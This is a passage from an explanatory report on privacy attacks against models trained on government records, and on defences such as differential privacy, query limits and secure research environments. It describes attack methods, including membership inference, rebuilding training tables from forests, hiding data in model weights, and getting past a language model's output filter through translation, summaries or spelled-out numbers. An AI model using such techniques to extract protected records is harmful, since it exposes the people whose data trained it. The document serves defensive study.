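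It is less clear how often this matters. Ward and colleagues report that the winner of a 2025 competition to attack synthetic databases used only the main table, and that entrants who used the links often did worse. Their attacks may have been too weak, or the links may have contained little extra information.

### One person in three files

Ruth is an invented resident of a region with 100,000 adults. The tax file lists her as self-employed and in a certain income band, which is true of 500 adults. The benefits file lists her as a single parent of three who rents her home, like 2,000 others. The health file lists her as a woman in her late forties with asthma, which is true of 1,000 adults. It also records that she has been treated for alcohol dependence, as have 4% of adults.

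If these descriptions were unrelated, the expected number of adults who fit all three would be

100,000 × 0.005 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.1

Ruth is therefore probably the only one. Such facts are often related, which can make matches more common, but even if they were ten times as common, we would expect only about one adult to fit. Linking the files makes her as unusual as the fisherman, although she looks much like hundreds of others in each separate file.

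Now suppose the benefits agency trains its overpayment model on the linked table. A caseworker who can see scores but not health records knows that investigators found an overpayment on Ruth's claim. The caseworker enters her details twice, with and without alcohol treatment, and does the same calculation as for the disability field. If the model has learned only general patterns and gives the overpayment a probability of 0.3 with treatment and 0.2 without, the chance that she had treatment is

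(0.04 × 0.3) / (0.04 × 0.3 + 0.96 × 0.2) ≈ 6%

If the model has memorised her row and gives 0.9 and 0.05 instead, the answer is about 43%.

| | Separate models | One model trained on the linked table |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who match Ruth's description | 500 to 2,000 in each file | Probably only Ruth |
| What the caseworker can infer about alcohol treatment | Little, because the benefits model has no such field | 6% from general patterns, or 43% if the model memorised her row |
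| What membership reveals | That she had treatment, if a clinic trained a model only on its alcohol patients | Only that she is an adult in the region |

As with the fraud suspects, pooling makes membership in the training data less revealing, but here only if the clinic also withdraws its old model. Linking can also give staff more facts to use in an attack. The greater risk comes from people who can see some of Ruth's details and query a model trained on the rest, because someone who can open her whole linked file has no need to attack a model.

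Repetition matters more if the agencies fine-tune a language model on their letters. Suppose Ruth's phone number appears five times in 100,000 benefits letters, and 20 times in 300,000 letters from all three agencies. Its frequency rises from 5 to 6.7 per 100,000 letters. The frequency of a neighbour's number that appears five times, only in the benefits letters, falls from 5 to 1.7. If Wei and colleagues' finding also holds in fine-tuning, pooling protects the neighbour but exposes Ruth slightly more, and the people who deal with the most agencies would gain least from dilution by other letters. Noor and colleagues kept the amount of other text fixed, so their results cannot show how far adding text would offset the extra copies.

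More records also give an attacker more chances. Askari and Golnari found that patients with more X-rays seemed more exposed, but mainly because each patient was scored by their most exposed image. The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be high even when nothing leaks, so judging risk by the number of records overstates it. Still, a privacy limit set for each record gives weaker protection to someone with many records.

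### Removing duplicates and names

Kandpal and colleagues found that removing duplicates from the training data made language models considerably more secure against the attacks they tested. But *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that the benefit disappeared for sequences that had originally appeared more than about 100 times, probably because the deduplication software had missed some near-duplicates.

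Common deduplication tools look for exact repeats of at least 50 tokens. Shilov and colleagues showed that four well-spaced changes to a 100-token passage can be enough to prevent its removal, while the model still memorises it. In The Pile, a large public collection of training text, almost 30% of duplicated sequences also had a near-copy that differed by at most four tokens.

Agency files pose a further problem because many repeated details appear in documents that are not duplicates. Ruth's tax return, tenancy letter and hospital referral may have only her address and phone number in common, and each agency may need its own document. To limit how often her details appear, someone has to know that all three records are hers. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) also warns that removing duplicates does not make it safe to train on medical records.

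Removing names is worth doing because it stops a model from learning them. But it leaves Ruth's unique combination of facts, just as the dates on which a mother gave birth remained in the Foresight data. Removing demographic details may not help much either. Askari and Golnari erased much of the information about age, sex and race from their X-ray summaries, and the membership AUC for the most exposed classifier barely changed, from 0.907 to 0.913. The erasure was incomplete, but the small change fits their finding that demographics were not what exposed patients.

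Removing identifiers can also make other protections harder to apply. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle and colleagues point out that de-identification makes it hard to tell whose records a model was trained on. An agency that wants to limit the number of records per person, or to find Ruth's records later and retrain without them, must either group each person's records before discarding the identifiers or keep a key that links them, which is then another sensitive file to protect.

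## Differential privacy

An agency cannot reliably predict which records a model will expose, so it needs a protection that covers every record, including unusual ones. Differential privacy provides this by adding enough random noise during training to obscure whether any one record was in the data. The parameter epsilon sets the strength of this guarantee, which holds even against attacks not yet invented.

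### Epsilon and delta

Suppose the benefits agency trains its risk model on all 50,000 claims, then again without the widowed fisherman's claim. Because training with noise is random, each table could produce many different models, some more probable than others. Differential privacy requires every possible result to be about as probable with his claim as without it. Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy Depends on Others*, give the usual definition:

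P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

M is the training procedure, D and D′ are any two tables that differ by one record, and S is any set of possible models. The rule must also hold when D and D′ are swapped.

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At an epsilon of 0.1, no result can be more than about 1.1 times as probable with the fisherman's claim as without it. At 1 the limit is 2.7 times, and at 5 it is 148 times. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for results that break the limit. It should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, an agency could pick one of its 50,000 claims at random, publish it in full, and still satisfy the definition with an epsilon of zero and a delta of 1/50,000.

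A single pair of epsilon and delta values does not fully describe the protection a training procedure gives. Kaiser and colleagues compared two procedures that both had an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 0.08, and found that one gave an attacker a clearly larger advantage. Every procedure has a curve of valid pairs, and these two curves met only at that pair. A delta of 0.08 is much too large for real records, but an agency comparing two products should still ask for the full curve.

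### Training with noise

The standard method for neural networks is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes ordinary training as follows:

1. Draw a random batch. If each claim has a 1% chance of selection, a batch contains about 500 claims.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each claim. The gradient shows how changing each parameter would affect the model's error on that claim.
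3. Clip each gradient. If its length ‖g‖ is above a limit C, multiply it by C/‖g‖. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 8 from the fisherman's claim shrinks to an eighth of its size.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to the total for each parameter. The noise follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ × C.
5. Adjust the parameters, and add this step to a running account of the privacy loss.

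With σ and C both at 1, if 500 claims all push the parameters in the same direction, their combined length is 500. The fisherman's claim can add no more than 1, which the noise easily hides. But the combined length of the noise grows with the size of the model and is about 1,000 across a million parameters, which is one reason private training of large models needs large batches.

The simplest way to account for the total loss is to add up the epsilons. A thousand steps with an epsilon of 0.01 each would total 10. However, the losses at different steps partly cancel out, so a standard theorem gives a much better figure for k steps:

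total ε = ε√(2k log(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With a delta of 1 in 100,000, the total epsilon for the same thousand steps is about 1.6. Modern privacy accounting software calculates a tighter bound, partly by taking into account that each claim is absent from most batches.

Once training ends, no one can weaken the guarantee using the model alone. It holds against a contractor who has the weights as well as a caseworker who sees only scores. But a second model trained on the same claims adds to the privacy loss. If two agencies each train a model on Ruth's records with an epsilon of 1, the guarantee against someone who has both models has an epsilon of 2.

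### Limits on membership inference

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let S be all the models that would lead the attacker to conclude that a record was in the training data. The probability of S with the record is then the detection rate, and the probability without it is the false-alarm rate:

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

Swapping the two tables gives another limit:

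detection rate ≤ 1 − (1 − false-alarm rate − δ) / e^ε

The table uses whichever limit is lower and leaves out delta. The last column follows from the same two limits.

| Epsilon | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false alarms | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 55% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.993 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.9997 |

In the earlier example of a million candidates, the attack detected 10% of members with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and about half of the candidates it flagged were members. An epsilon of 1 would cap detection at 0.27% of members at the same false-alarm rate, so fewer than 3% of the flagged candidates would be members.

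These are worst-case limits, which hold even if the attacker knows every other record in the table. Most real attackers know much less, so a model with an epsilon of 8 may resist every attack anyone tries, though the guarantee does not ensure that it will.

### Limits on reconstruction

A similar limit applies to an attacker who tries to work out what a record contains:

P(correct | trained with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(correct | trained without it) + δ

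The probability on the right is the population baseline. For a random ten-digit case reference it is one in 10 billion, and an epsilon of 5 raises it only to about one in 67 million. Delta may then be the larger risk, since it is commonly set to one in 100,000.

The limit is much weaker for yes-or-no facts. In the first example of leakage, an attacker correctly guessed the disability field for 80% of claimants in the training data and 62% of those left out. With a baseline of 62%, an epsilon of 1 allows accuracy of up to 86%, so it would not have ruled out that attack. An agency that mainly wants to stop a language model from repeating case references can therefore accept a larger epsilon than one that wants to hide a diagnosis.

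### People with several records

These limits apply to one record, but a person may have many. Suppose a model has an epsilon of 1 per record and a claimant has five claims in the table. Removing the claims one at a time can change the probability of a result by up to a factor of e at each step, or e⁵ in total, so the effective epsilon for that claimant is 5. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the main limit on detection becomes 148%, which has no effect, and the other limit allows a detection rate of 99.3%. The effective delta also grows, to about 86 times its original size.

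Knolle and colleagues looked for this effect in models trained on electrocardiograms and mammograms. They trained 200 models at each of several strengths of record-level protection. Stronger protection made membership inference less successful for all patients, and in most cases its success stayed within the limit for a single record for every patient. At an epsilon of 1, however, it exceeded that limit for some patients. They expected this and concluded that protecting everyone fully requires a guarantee for each patient.

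The arithmetic supports that conclusion better than the measurements do. The mammogram collection averages 18.5 images per patient, and each patient's score was the highest AUC among their images. For the type of noise in these models, an epsilon of 1 limits the AUC to roughly 0.57. The measurement error for one image is about 0.04, so the highest of 18 readings could exceed 0.57 by chance.

The software can protect people instead of records by sampling people, combining all of each person's records into one gradient and clipping that gradient. The same epsilon then applies to everyone, however many records they have. The main drawback is lower accuracy, because someone with five claims can influence the model no more than someone with one. An agency could instead keep record-level training and use an epsilon of 0.2 per record, which protects a person with five claims at an epsilon of 1.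 But this needs about five times as much noise, and the agency must also cap the number of claims per person.

Both methods depend on matching each person's records correctly. If the software treats two spellings of Ruth's name as two people, her real epsilon is twice the stated one.

An agency might also let people choose their own level of protection. A common way to do this is to sample the records of cautious people less often, which requires sampling everyone else more often to keep batches the same size. Kaiser and colleagues found that one person's risk therefore depends on what others choose, even though the epsilon and delta promised to that person still hold. Colluding participants or the organiser could choose their own settings to raise a target's risk, and attacks succeeded against 62% of the people targeted. Kaiser and colleagues propose also promising each person a limit on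 this extra risk.

### Private forests

Gorgé and colleagues tested whether an attacker could still rebuild the training table of a random forest trained with differential privacy. They used the same court, census and credit data as the original attack on forests, again with 100 records at a time.

The tested software chooses each tree's questions at random, without looking at the records, then adds noise to the counts in the leaves. Every tree uses all the records, so the trees share the total epsilon. With 10 trees and a total of 5, each tree gets 0.5, and the noise moves each count up or down by an average of 2 before rounding.

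The attacker again uses a constraint solver, but now the true counts are unknown too. Since the attacker knows how the software generates noise, the solver can search for the set of records that makes the noise in the counts most probable. The table below shows the share of values the attack got wrong on the court records, with trees up to five questions deep. Random guessing gets 21% wrong.

| Total epsilon | 5 trees | 10 trees | 30 trees |
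|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 29% | 32% |
| 1 | 15% | 16% | 27% |
| 5 | 8% | 7% | 25% |
| 10 | 6% | 6% | 9% |
| 30 | 6% | 5% | 7% |

At an epsilon of 0.1 the attack gained nothing, but the forests often predicted no better than always giving the most common outcome. Nearly all the forests that made useful predictions also helped the attacker. The few exceptions had either a single tree or at least 20. Adding trees to an ordinary forest gives an attacker more information, but in a differentially private one it also divides epsilon among more trees, which makes every count noisier.

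Gorgé and colleagues conclude that a model can satisfy differential privacy and still leak much of its training data. However, part of what they measured may not be leakage. Differential privacy allows a forest to reveal population patterns, which random guessing ignores. Those patterns could explain much of the fall in error from 21% to 15% at an epsilon of 1. The 7% error at an epsilon of 5 is harder to explain this way, but the privacy guarantee is very weak at that epsilon.

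The small tables also made it unusually hard to combine privacy with accuracy. Noise that averages 2 badly distorts the leaf counts when only 100 records are spread across a tree, but matters little when thousands of claims reach each leaf. An agency with 50,000 claims should be able to make useful predictions with a much smaller epsilon than a clinic with 100 patients. The agency could also release only the noisy majority outcome for each leaf, as IBM's privacy software does, though Gorgé and colleagues did not test their attack on that design.

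### Private language models

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, from scratch with differential privacy and released it in September 2025. Its privacy guarantee has an epsilon of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google found no memorised text when it prompted the model with the openings of training passages. But Google estimates that private training produces models about as capable as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier.

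VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee covers only its original training data, so the model could still leak the values that Noor and colleagues planted when they fine-tuned it without differential privacy. An agency that starts from a differentially private model still has to protect its own documents during fine-tuning.

The evidence on private fine-tuning is mixed. Szep and colleagues tested it on a model trained on hospital discharge reports, using an epsilon between 2 and 8. It reduced the number of times the model produced any name from the collection by more than 60%, the largest reduction of any method they tested, and it required no list of names. But training was unstable. It often needed larger batches and more time, results varied widely between runs, and the models sometimes repeated themselves when attacked. When preference training was added afterwards, the model revealed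 no names in its most probable continuations, but it leaked more over repeated random attempts than a model with preference training alone.

The loss of quality can be large, as it was for Noor and colleagues' private Llama model. Knolle and colleagues are more optimistic, citing recent work in which models with strong privacy guarantees performed almost as well as ordinary ones. Much of that work was on image classification, so an agency should measure the loss on its own task before ruling out private training.

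### Population patterns and shared secrets

Differential privacy does not hide population patterns, so a private version of the diabetes model would still predict a neighbour's illness from the neighbour's symptoms. It also gives little protection to a secret that appears in many records. If an informant's code name is in 200 intelligence reports, an epsilon of 1 per report becomes an effective epsilon of 200 for the code name. To solve this, the agency would have to group every report that mentions the informant, including any that use a different name. Grouping the reports by author or by suspect would not be enough.

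### The cost to small groups

Limiting memorisation also limits what a model can learn from a rare case. At an epsilon of 1, if models trained without the fisherman's claim predict his overpayment 5% of the time, models trained with it can do so no more than about 14% of the time. An epsilon of at least 2.9 is needed to reach the 95% in the earlier example. By Feldman's argument, the loss of accuracy falls mainly on future claimants like him. Clipping adds to this loss, because records that a model predicts badly tend to have the largest gradients and so lose most of their influence.

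The protection can also differ between groups. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, measured this on images of handwritten digits, treating each digit as a group. They scored membership inference on a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect accuracy. The gap between the most and least exposed digits was 4.9 points with ordinary training and 3.5 with private training.

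Older tests, which set one threshold for everybody or for each group, instead suggested that private training slightly widened the gap. Yang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each image, which detects more of the risk to individuals. They also found that groups with larger gradients were more exposed, and narrowed the gap by setting a different clipping limit for each group. Images of digits are a poor substitute for claimants' data, but an agency could run the same comparison on its own groups. It should also check accuracy, since clipping an exposed group more tightly could make the model less accurate for those people.

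### Checking a supplier's claim

An agency that buys a model may get little more than an assurance that the model is "differentially private". NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226), published in 2025, explains how to examine such a claim. It arranges the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, where each part depends on those below it.

The top covers epsilon and the unit of privacy, which is whatever the guarantee covers, such as one claim or one person. Neither means much without the other, because an epsilon of 1 per claim may protect a frequent claimant less than an epsilon of 3 per person. The middle covers the choice of algorithm, its effects on accuracy and bias, and whether the software implements it correctly. For example, careless rounding in the software can let an attacker work out the noise. The base covers security, access to the raw data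 and how the agency collected it.

The base matters because the guarantee covers only what the training procedure releases. A small epsilon on the final model does not protect claimants against leaks from an unprotected copy of the claims that the supplier keeps, or from an ordinary model that the supplier first trained to choose the settings and then shared. The guide also describes common mistakes, which it calls privacy hazards. An agency can use attacks to test whether a supplier's epsilon is plausible.

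### The 2020 census

The best-known government use of differential privacy is the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau adopted it for the census after reconstructing records from its 2010 tables. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), an open statement by one of the inventors of differential privacy and other researchers, says that to protect privacy, the Bureau had already been swapping census records since 1990, adding noise to workforce statistics since 2002, and using differential privacy for commuting data since 2008.

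For the 2020 redistricting tables, the Bureau set a total epsilon of 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for housing. Since e^17.14 is about 28 million, the formal guarantee places almost no limit on what someone could infer by combining all the tables on people. The guarantee is stronger against someone who uses only a few of them, because the Bureau divided the total among many statistics.

The dispute over accuracy is mainly about small places. If a count's share of epsilon is 0.1, the kind of noise used in Gorgé and colleagues' forests changes the count by an average of 10 people. That is trivial in a county of 100,000, but it can make the figure for a block of 16 people useless. Tax Policy Center's *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* argues that the noise let the Bureau publish more detailed tables and be more open about how privacy protection affected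 their quality. Swapping also distorts figures for small areas, but readers cannot see by how much.

### The ban on noise

The Census Bureau had planned to use differential privacy again in 2030, but the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) now prohibits noise in any statistical product from the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order, DAO 216-26, took effect on 4 June. The department allowed no public comment beforehand, according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026).

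Under the order, agencies should preferably coarsen figures by rounding them, grouping them or giving ranges, and may withhold them only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban includes swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau cannot return to its 2010 methods either. It presents the change as a response to concerns that noise had made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

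Dwork argues that the motive is political. She quotes the Center for Renewing America, founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, which complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status even if the census asked about it. Federal law already forbids the Census Bureau from publishing data that identify a person.

Coarsening can also fail to protect anyone, as an example adapted from Dwork shows. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The Bureau hides the individual firms by publishing only totals for pairs of them:

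- both firms in North Bend: 17 employees
- both firms in South Bend: 28
- both breweries: 32
- both bottling companies: 13
- the two publicly owned firms, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company: 20

Adding the first and last totals counts the North Bend brewery twice and each bottling company once. Subtracting the 13 bottling employees leaves 24, so the brewery has 12 employees, and the other three figures follow. Leaving out the last total would prevent this, but the Bureau would have to check for such combinations across all its tables. Differential privacy limits what all the tables reveal together, so the Bureau does not have to foresee each combination.

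The Association of Public Data Users (APDU) accepts in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that putting accuracy first is a legitimate policy choice, but objects that rounding is often less accurate than modern noise methods. It also expects rural areas to lose the most, and gives the example of Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 residents. The Census Bureau acknowledges that coarsening and suppression can reduce detail, especially for small areas and groups. Small areas, whose figures noise distorts most, may therefore get less detailed figures or none.

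In August the Bureau indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations that use census data, blamed the order and asked the Commerce Secretary to resolve the problem. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that Census leaders said at a statistics conference that month that they were not discontinuing any data products. Their statement leaves open how much detail the products will keep.

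The Bureau plans to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish changing the American Community Survey by 2029. Tables it has already released, including those from 2020, will stay as they are.

The order does not stop a tax or benefits agency from training a model with differential privacy. Its effect on a model released by the Census Bureau is less clear. The order defines noise as random values added to entries in a dataset, whereas differentially private training adds them to gradients. But the Bureau applies the policy to any information it publishes that its staff or contractors produced from confidential census data, which could include a trained model.

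## Limits on who can query a model and what it returns

An agency can restrict what users see, how often they can query a model and who holds the model's files, all without changing how it trains the model. These limits usually reduce accuracy less than differential privacy does. But any memorised details remain in the model, and anyone who gets past the limits can recover them.

### Rounding or hiding scores

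In the earlier membership example, the benefits agency's model gave a claim's true outcome a probability of 0.87, while models trained without the claim typically gave it about 0.73. Rounding to the nearest 0.05, which made the faces in the 2015 study unrecognisable, gives 0.85 and 0.75, so an attacker can still tell them apart. If the agency shows only "review" or "pay" and reviews every claim scored above 0.5, both probabilities produce the same label, and the attacker can't tell from it whether the model was trained on the claim.

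Hiding scores helps least when a model has strongly memorised a record. Memorisation raised the widowed fisherman's score from 0.10 to 0.90, which changed his label from "pay" to "review". An attacker can see that change without seeing the score.

Attackers can still search for a face using labels alone, by testing small changes to an image. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence based on smoothing. The system adds different random noise to many copies of each submitted image and returns the label the model gives most often. Small changes to the image then rarely alter the label, so the attacker can't tell which ones bring it closer to the face. On a face classifier, smoothing cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 4%.

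A milder smoothing setting kept the classifier 98.4% accurate and let 21% of attacks succeed. Jin and colleagues got similar protection from differentially private training only when accuracy fell to 61.7%. This comparison overstates the advantage of smoothing, because differential privacy limits the influence of one training record, while the attack recovers a likeness that many photographs of the same person may share. The two defences address different leaks, and an agency could use both.

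Smoothing did less against attribute inference. In a test with one hidden numerical field, it increased the median width of the range of values consistent with the model's answer from 23.5 to 30.0. Smoothing also did not prevent model extraction, and an attacker who has built an imitation of the model can query that imitation without limit.

### Query limits and logs

How much a query limit helps depends on how many queries an attack needs. The table applies a limit of 100 queries a day to attacks from earlier sections.

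| Attack | Queries to the agency's model | Time at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference on one person, using LiRA | 1 | Same day |
| Attribute inference on one yes-or-no field | 2 | Same day |
| One step of a face search that estimates the gradient from scores | About 20,000 | 200 days |
| A 90% chance of extracting one of the easiest texts in Hayes and colleagues' experiment | About 230,000 | More than 6 years |
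| Membership inference on a million candidates | 1,000,000 | 27 years |

LiRA needs so few queries because the attacker does most of the computation on reference models, which the agency does not control. A query limit can therefore stop an attacker from searching a whole population for members of the training set, but it gives almost no protection to a person the attacker has already chosen. Extra accounts also weaken the limit. With 50 accounts, the face search takes four days per step instead of 200.

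Logs can help detect the attacks that need few queries. A caseworker who enters Ruth's details twice, changing only whether she has had alcohol treatment, leaves a pattern that software can look for. Someone correcting a typing mistake leaves the same pattern, so a supervisor would have to follow up each alert. Logs are more likely to deter staff, whom the agency can identify and discipline, than an outsider with a stolen password. The logs also contain the details of everyone whose case a user entered, so the agency has to protect them as it protects the claims.

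### Filters on generated text

An agency that trains a language model on caseworkers' notes can compare each answer with the notes and block long exact matches. This keeps the model from repeating a note word for word, but a user can still get the contents by asking for them in Spanish, as a summary, or with the phone number spelled out in words. The filter also misses a one-word diagnosis such as "HIV", and blocking every mention of that word would make the model useless to a clinic.

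A filter that blocks outputs matching the training data can reveal what that data contains. Suppose someone with a copy of a letter asks the model to repeat it, and the system blocks the answer. If the system normally repeats similar letters, that person can infer that this one was probably in the training data. An agency can reduce this risk by also blocking outputs that repeat long passages from the user's prompt, whether or not those passages match the training data.

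### Keeping the weights secret

Software between the user and the model enforces limits on scores, queries and text. Someone who has the model's files can run it without that software, and can also use white-box attacks such as rebuilding a forest's training table.

Secrecy works only while every copy of the model stays under control, including backups, test versions and any that a contractor holds. After a theft or publication, the agency can't recall the model, and replacing it does not protect the people whose records trained it. Differential privacy still holds after a theft. An agency can get some of the same benefit by removing information a recipient does not need, such as the counts in a decision forest, before it shares the model files.

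### What a secure environment has to check

Government researchers often train models inside a secure data environment, also called a trusted research environment. Approved researchers can analyse records there, but staff check every result before it leaves. UK facilities commonly organise their rules under the "Five Safes": safe projects, people, settings, data and outputs.

The checks on outputs were developed for tables and ordinary statistics. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, give the example of a table showing that one female accountant from Cornwall has died of a new Covid variant. A checker can spot the count of one and withhold it. Regression coefficients usually need little checking, because there are few of them and each summarises many people.

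A trained model resembles a regression with far more coefficients, but checkers can't treat it the same way because it may hold millions of parameters in a file that no person can read. Some types of model also store training records. A support vector machine, for example, often predicts a new case by comparing it with training records near the boundary between two outcomes, so its file has to include those records. Ritchie and colleagues warn that researchers may not realise this when they ask to take a model out, and that checkers may be unable to tell the records from the parameters.

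A dishonest researcher could also hide data in a model. Changing the last eight bits of each parameter usually has almost no effect on a neural network's predictions. In a model with a million parameters, those bits could hold eight million bits of hidden data. If each benefit claim contains about 100 bits, that is enough for the whole table of 50,000 claims. Ritchie and colleagues know of no evidence that researchers have smuggled data out in ordinary results, but a model can hold more data, and the smuggling is less likely to be discovered. One safeguard they suggest is requiring researchers to show that a particular piece of code produced the model.

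There is also no agreed standard for what counts as a leak. A reconstructed scan of an unusual tumour may be inexact but still recognisable to the people who treated the patient. Computer scientists tend to ask how often an attacker's guesses are right. Staff of secure environments also worry about an attacker who wrongly believes a guess is right, since this can damage public trust and harm the person named.

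### GRAIMATTER and SACRO

In 2022 a UK project called GRAIMATTER drafted rules for releasing models from secure environments, because these facilities had no mature process for doing so (Jefferson, Liley and colleagues, 2022, *GRAIMATTER Green Paper*). The eight-month project included attack experiments and five public workshops. According to Reel, Cole and Jefferson, in *GRAIMATTER developing guidelines for the safe deployment of artificial intelligence models*, the project advised that researchers should declare the risks when they apply for data and use training software that restricts dangerous settings. Staff should attack each model before releasing it, and some models may not be safe to release.

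Reel and colleagues also warn that a model trained on personal data may itself count as personal data. If an attacker can extract records from a model file, giving someone the file may amount to giving them the records. The agency would then need to control who receives the model, where they keep it and when they delete it, as it would for a copy of records from the database.

A related project, SACRO, helped to fund SACRO-ML, a software package that puts part of this advice into practice. Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*. The package works both before and after training. Before training, it warns researchers about risky settings. For example, a common decision-tree program allows a leaf to contain a single training record by default, so a facility can set a higher minimum in a file that researchers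 can't edit.

After training, the software attacks the model. It runs LiRA, and also a stronger membership test that learns from the model's answers on the real training and test records. No outsider would normally have both sets, so the result is meant as a worst case that also allows for attacks not yet invented. For attribute inference, the software hides one field at a time and calculates

attribute risk ratio = share of training records guessed correctly / share of test records guessed correctly

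The test records supply the population baseline. In the earlier disability example, the rates of 80% for claimants in the training data and 62% for those left out give a ratio of about 1.3. Smith and colleagues count a model as leaking only when the ratio is above 1. Because the ratio is an average, it can hide one exposed claimant among 50,000. Smith and colleagues object to average measures for this reason, and LiRA's results for individual records are a better measure of that claimant's exposure.

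The software they describe also lacks an attack that rebuilds a forest's training table. A minimum leaf size would make the counts less revealing, but an attacker could still combine counts from many trees.

Some facilities already use these methods, including the Health Informatics Centre (HIC) in Dundee, which runs a secure environment for health research. According to HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*, a technical expert with full access to each model's parameters attacks it and reports the worst-case results. Staff also review the training data, contracts and ethics approvals, and they can refuse release. HIC treats moving a model between two projects inside the facility as a release and a new import. It also asks for evidence that an incoming model was trained only on data that HIC is allowed to host.

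If a model can't be released, other scientists can't use it to reproduce results. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a compromise among its 28 recommendations: keep the model in its secure environment and let outsiders query it through a secure system. The paper also proposes basing the level of checking on how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. A model that predicts bed shortages could then be released after a short review, while one trained on psychiatric histories might never be released.

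### The handling of life2vec

Researchers trained life2vec, a model of life histories, on register data that Statistics Denmark, the national statistics agency, holds on roughly six million people. They published their code after removing file paths, but other researchers can obtain the model's weights, experiment logs and related outputs only under Statistics Denmark's research rules.

Statistics Denmark's *Rules for data safety under the micro data scheme* allow users to take out general results but not personal or individual data. A table of average incomes is general and a person's tax record is individual, but a model's parameters fit neither category well because they are meant to capture general patterns and may also contain memorised details. Keeping the weights under the research rules avoids the risk of misclassifying them. NHS England similarly kept the Foresight model in the same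 secure environment as the records.

Restricting access to the model did not prevent fraud that exploited its reputation. The Local, a news site, reported that fraudulent websites offered people a life-expectancy prediction from the "death calculator", often in exchange for their personal details. The researchers said that the real software was private and not on the internet.

Keeping the weights inside the facility also makes independent testing harder. An outside specialist who suspects that life2vec memorised someone's history needs approved access before running an attack, so the public depends more on tests by the original team and the facility's staff.

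### The Pentagon's plan

A secure facility keeps outsiders away from a model, but it does not determine what each insider should be able to learn from it. This became a public issue in March 2026, when MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data.

Commercial models already worked on classified networks, where they could answer questions about secret documents without being trained on them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* explains that training would put surveillance reports or battlefield assessments into the models' parameters. The training would take place in accredited data centres on a copy of a company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance.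 An official said that the Pentagon would first test how well the models worked after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

Those arrangements address leaks to the company and the public. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, Aalok Mehta, who had led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, was more concerned about leaks within the Pentagon. If the whole department used one model, it could expose secrets to staff not cleared to see them.

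A document store can keep a separate access list for each file, but a model normally mixes what it learned from all the files into one set of parameters. Developers can train the model to refuse when an analyst cleared for Iraq asks about agents in China, but refusal does not remove what the model has memorised, as the attacks on ChatGPT showed. An analyst who is not trying to get around the rules could also ask about Iraqi arms purchases and receive a memorised detail from a Chinese source's report, and the analyst and the model's operators might not recognise where it came from.

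The same problem could arise if civilian agencies pooled their records. A housing officer and a tax inspector might use one language model trained on both agencies' letters, although neither is allowed to read the other's files.

Later reports describe wider use of commercial models but do not establish whether the training plan went ahead. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reported that these became the basis for AI tools now running on classified networks. At the end of August 2026, the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

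Meanwhile, the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons. In September, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). No public report appears to confirm that a company has begun training a model on classified data.

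If the Pentagon had trained its secrets into Anthropic's model, it would have had to repeat the training on another company's model when it changed suppliers, then destroy every copy of the old weights or guard them as classified material. When a model only reads documents, an agency can replace the model without moving the documents.

### A separate model for each permission level

One alternative is to train several models and let each user query only those that match their permissions. This is simple with three ranked levels of secrecy. The first model trains on data from the lowest level, the second on data from the two lowest, and the third on all the data.

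Need-to-know rules are harder to reproduce because they divide information by subject as well as by rank. With ten subjects, users could hold 1,023 combinations of permissions, and each combination would need its own model. Training one model per subject reduces the number to ten, but no model learns how facts in different subjects are connected, which may have been the reason for training on the data.

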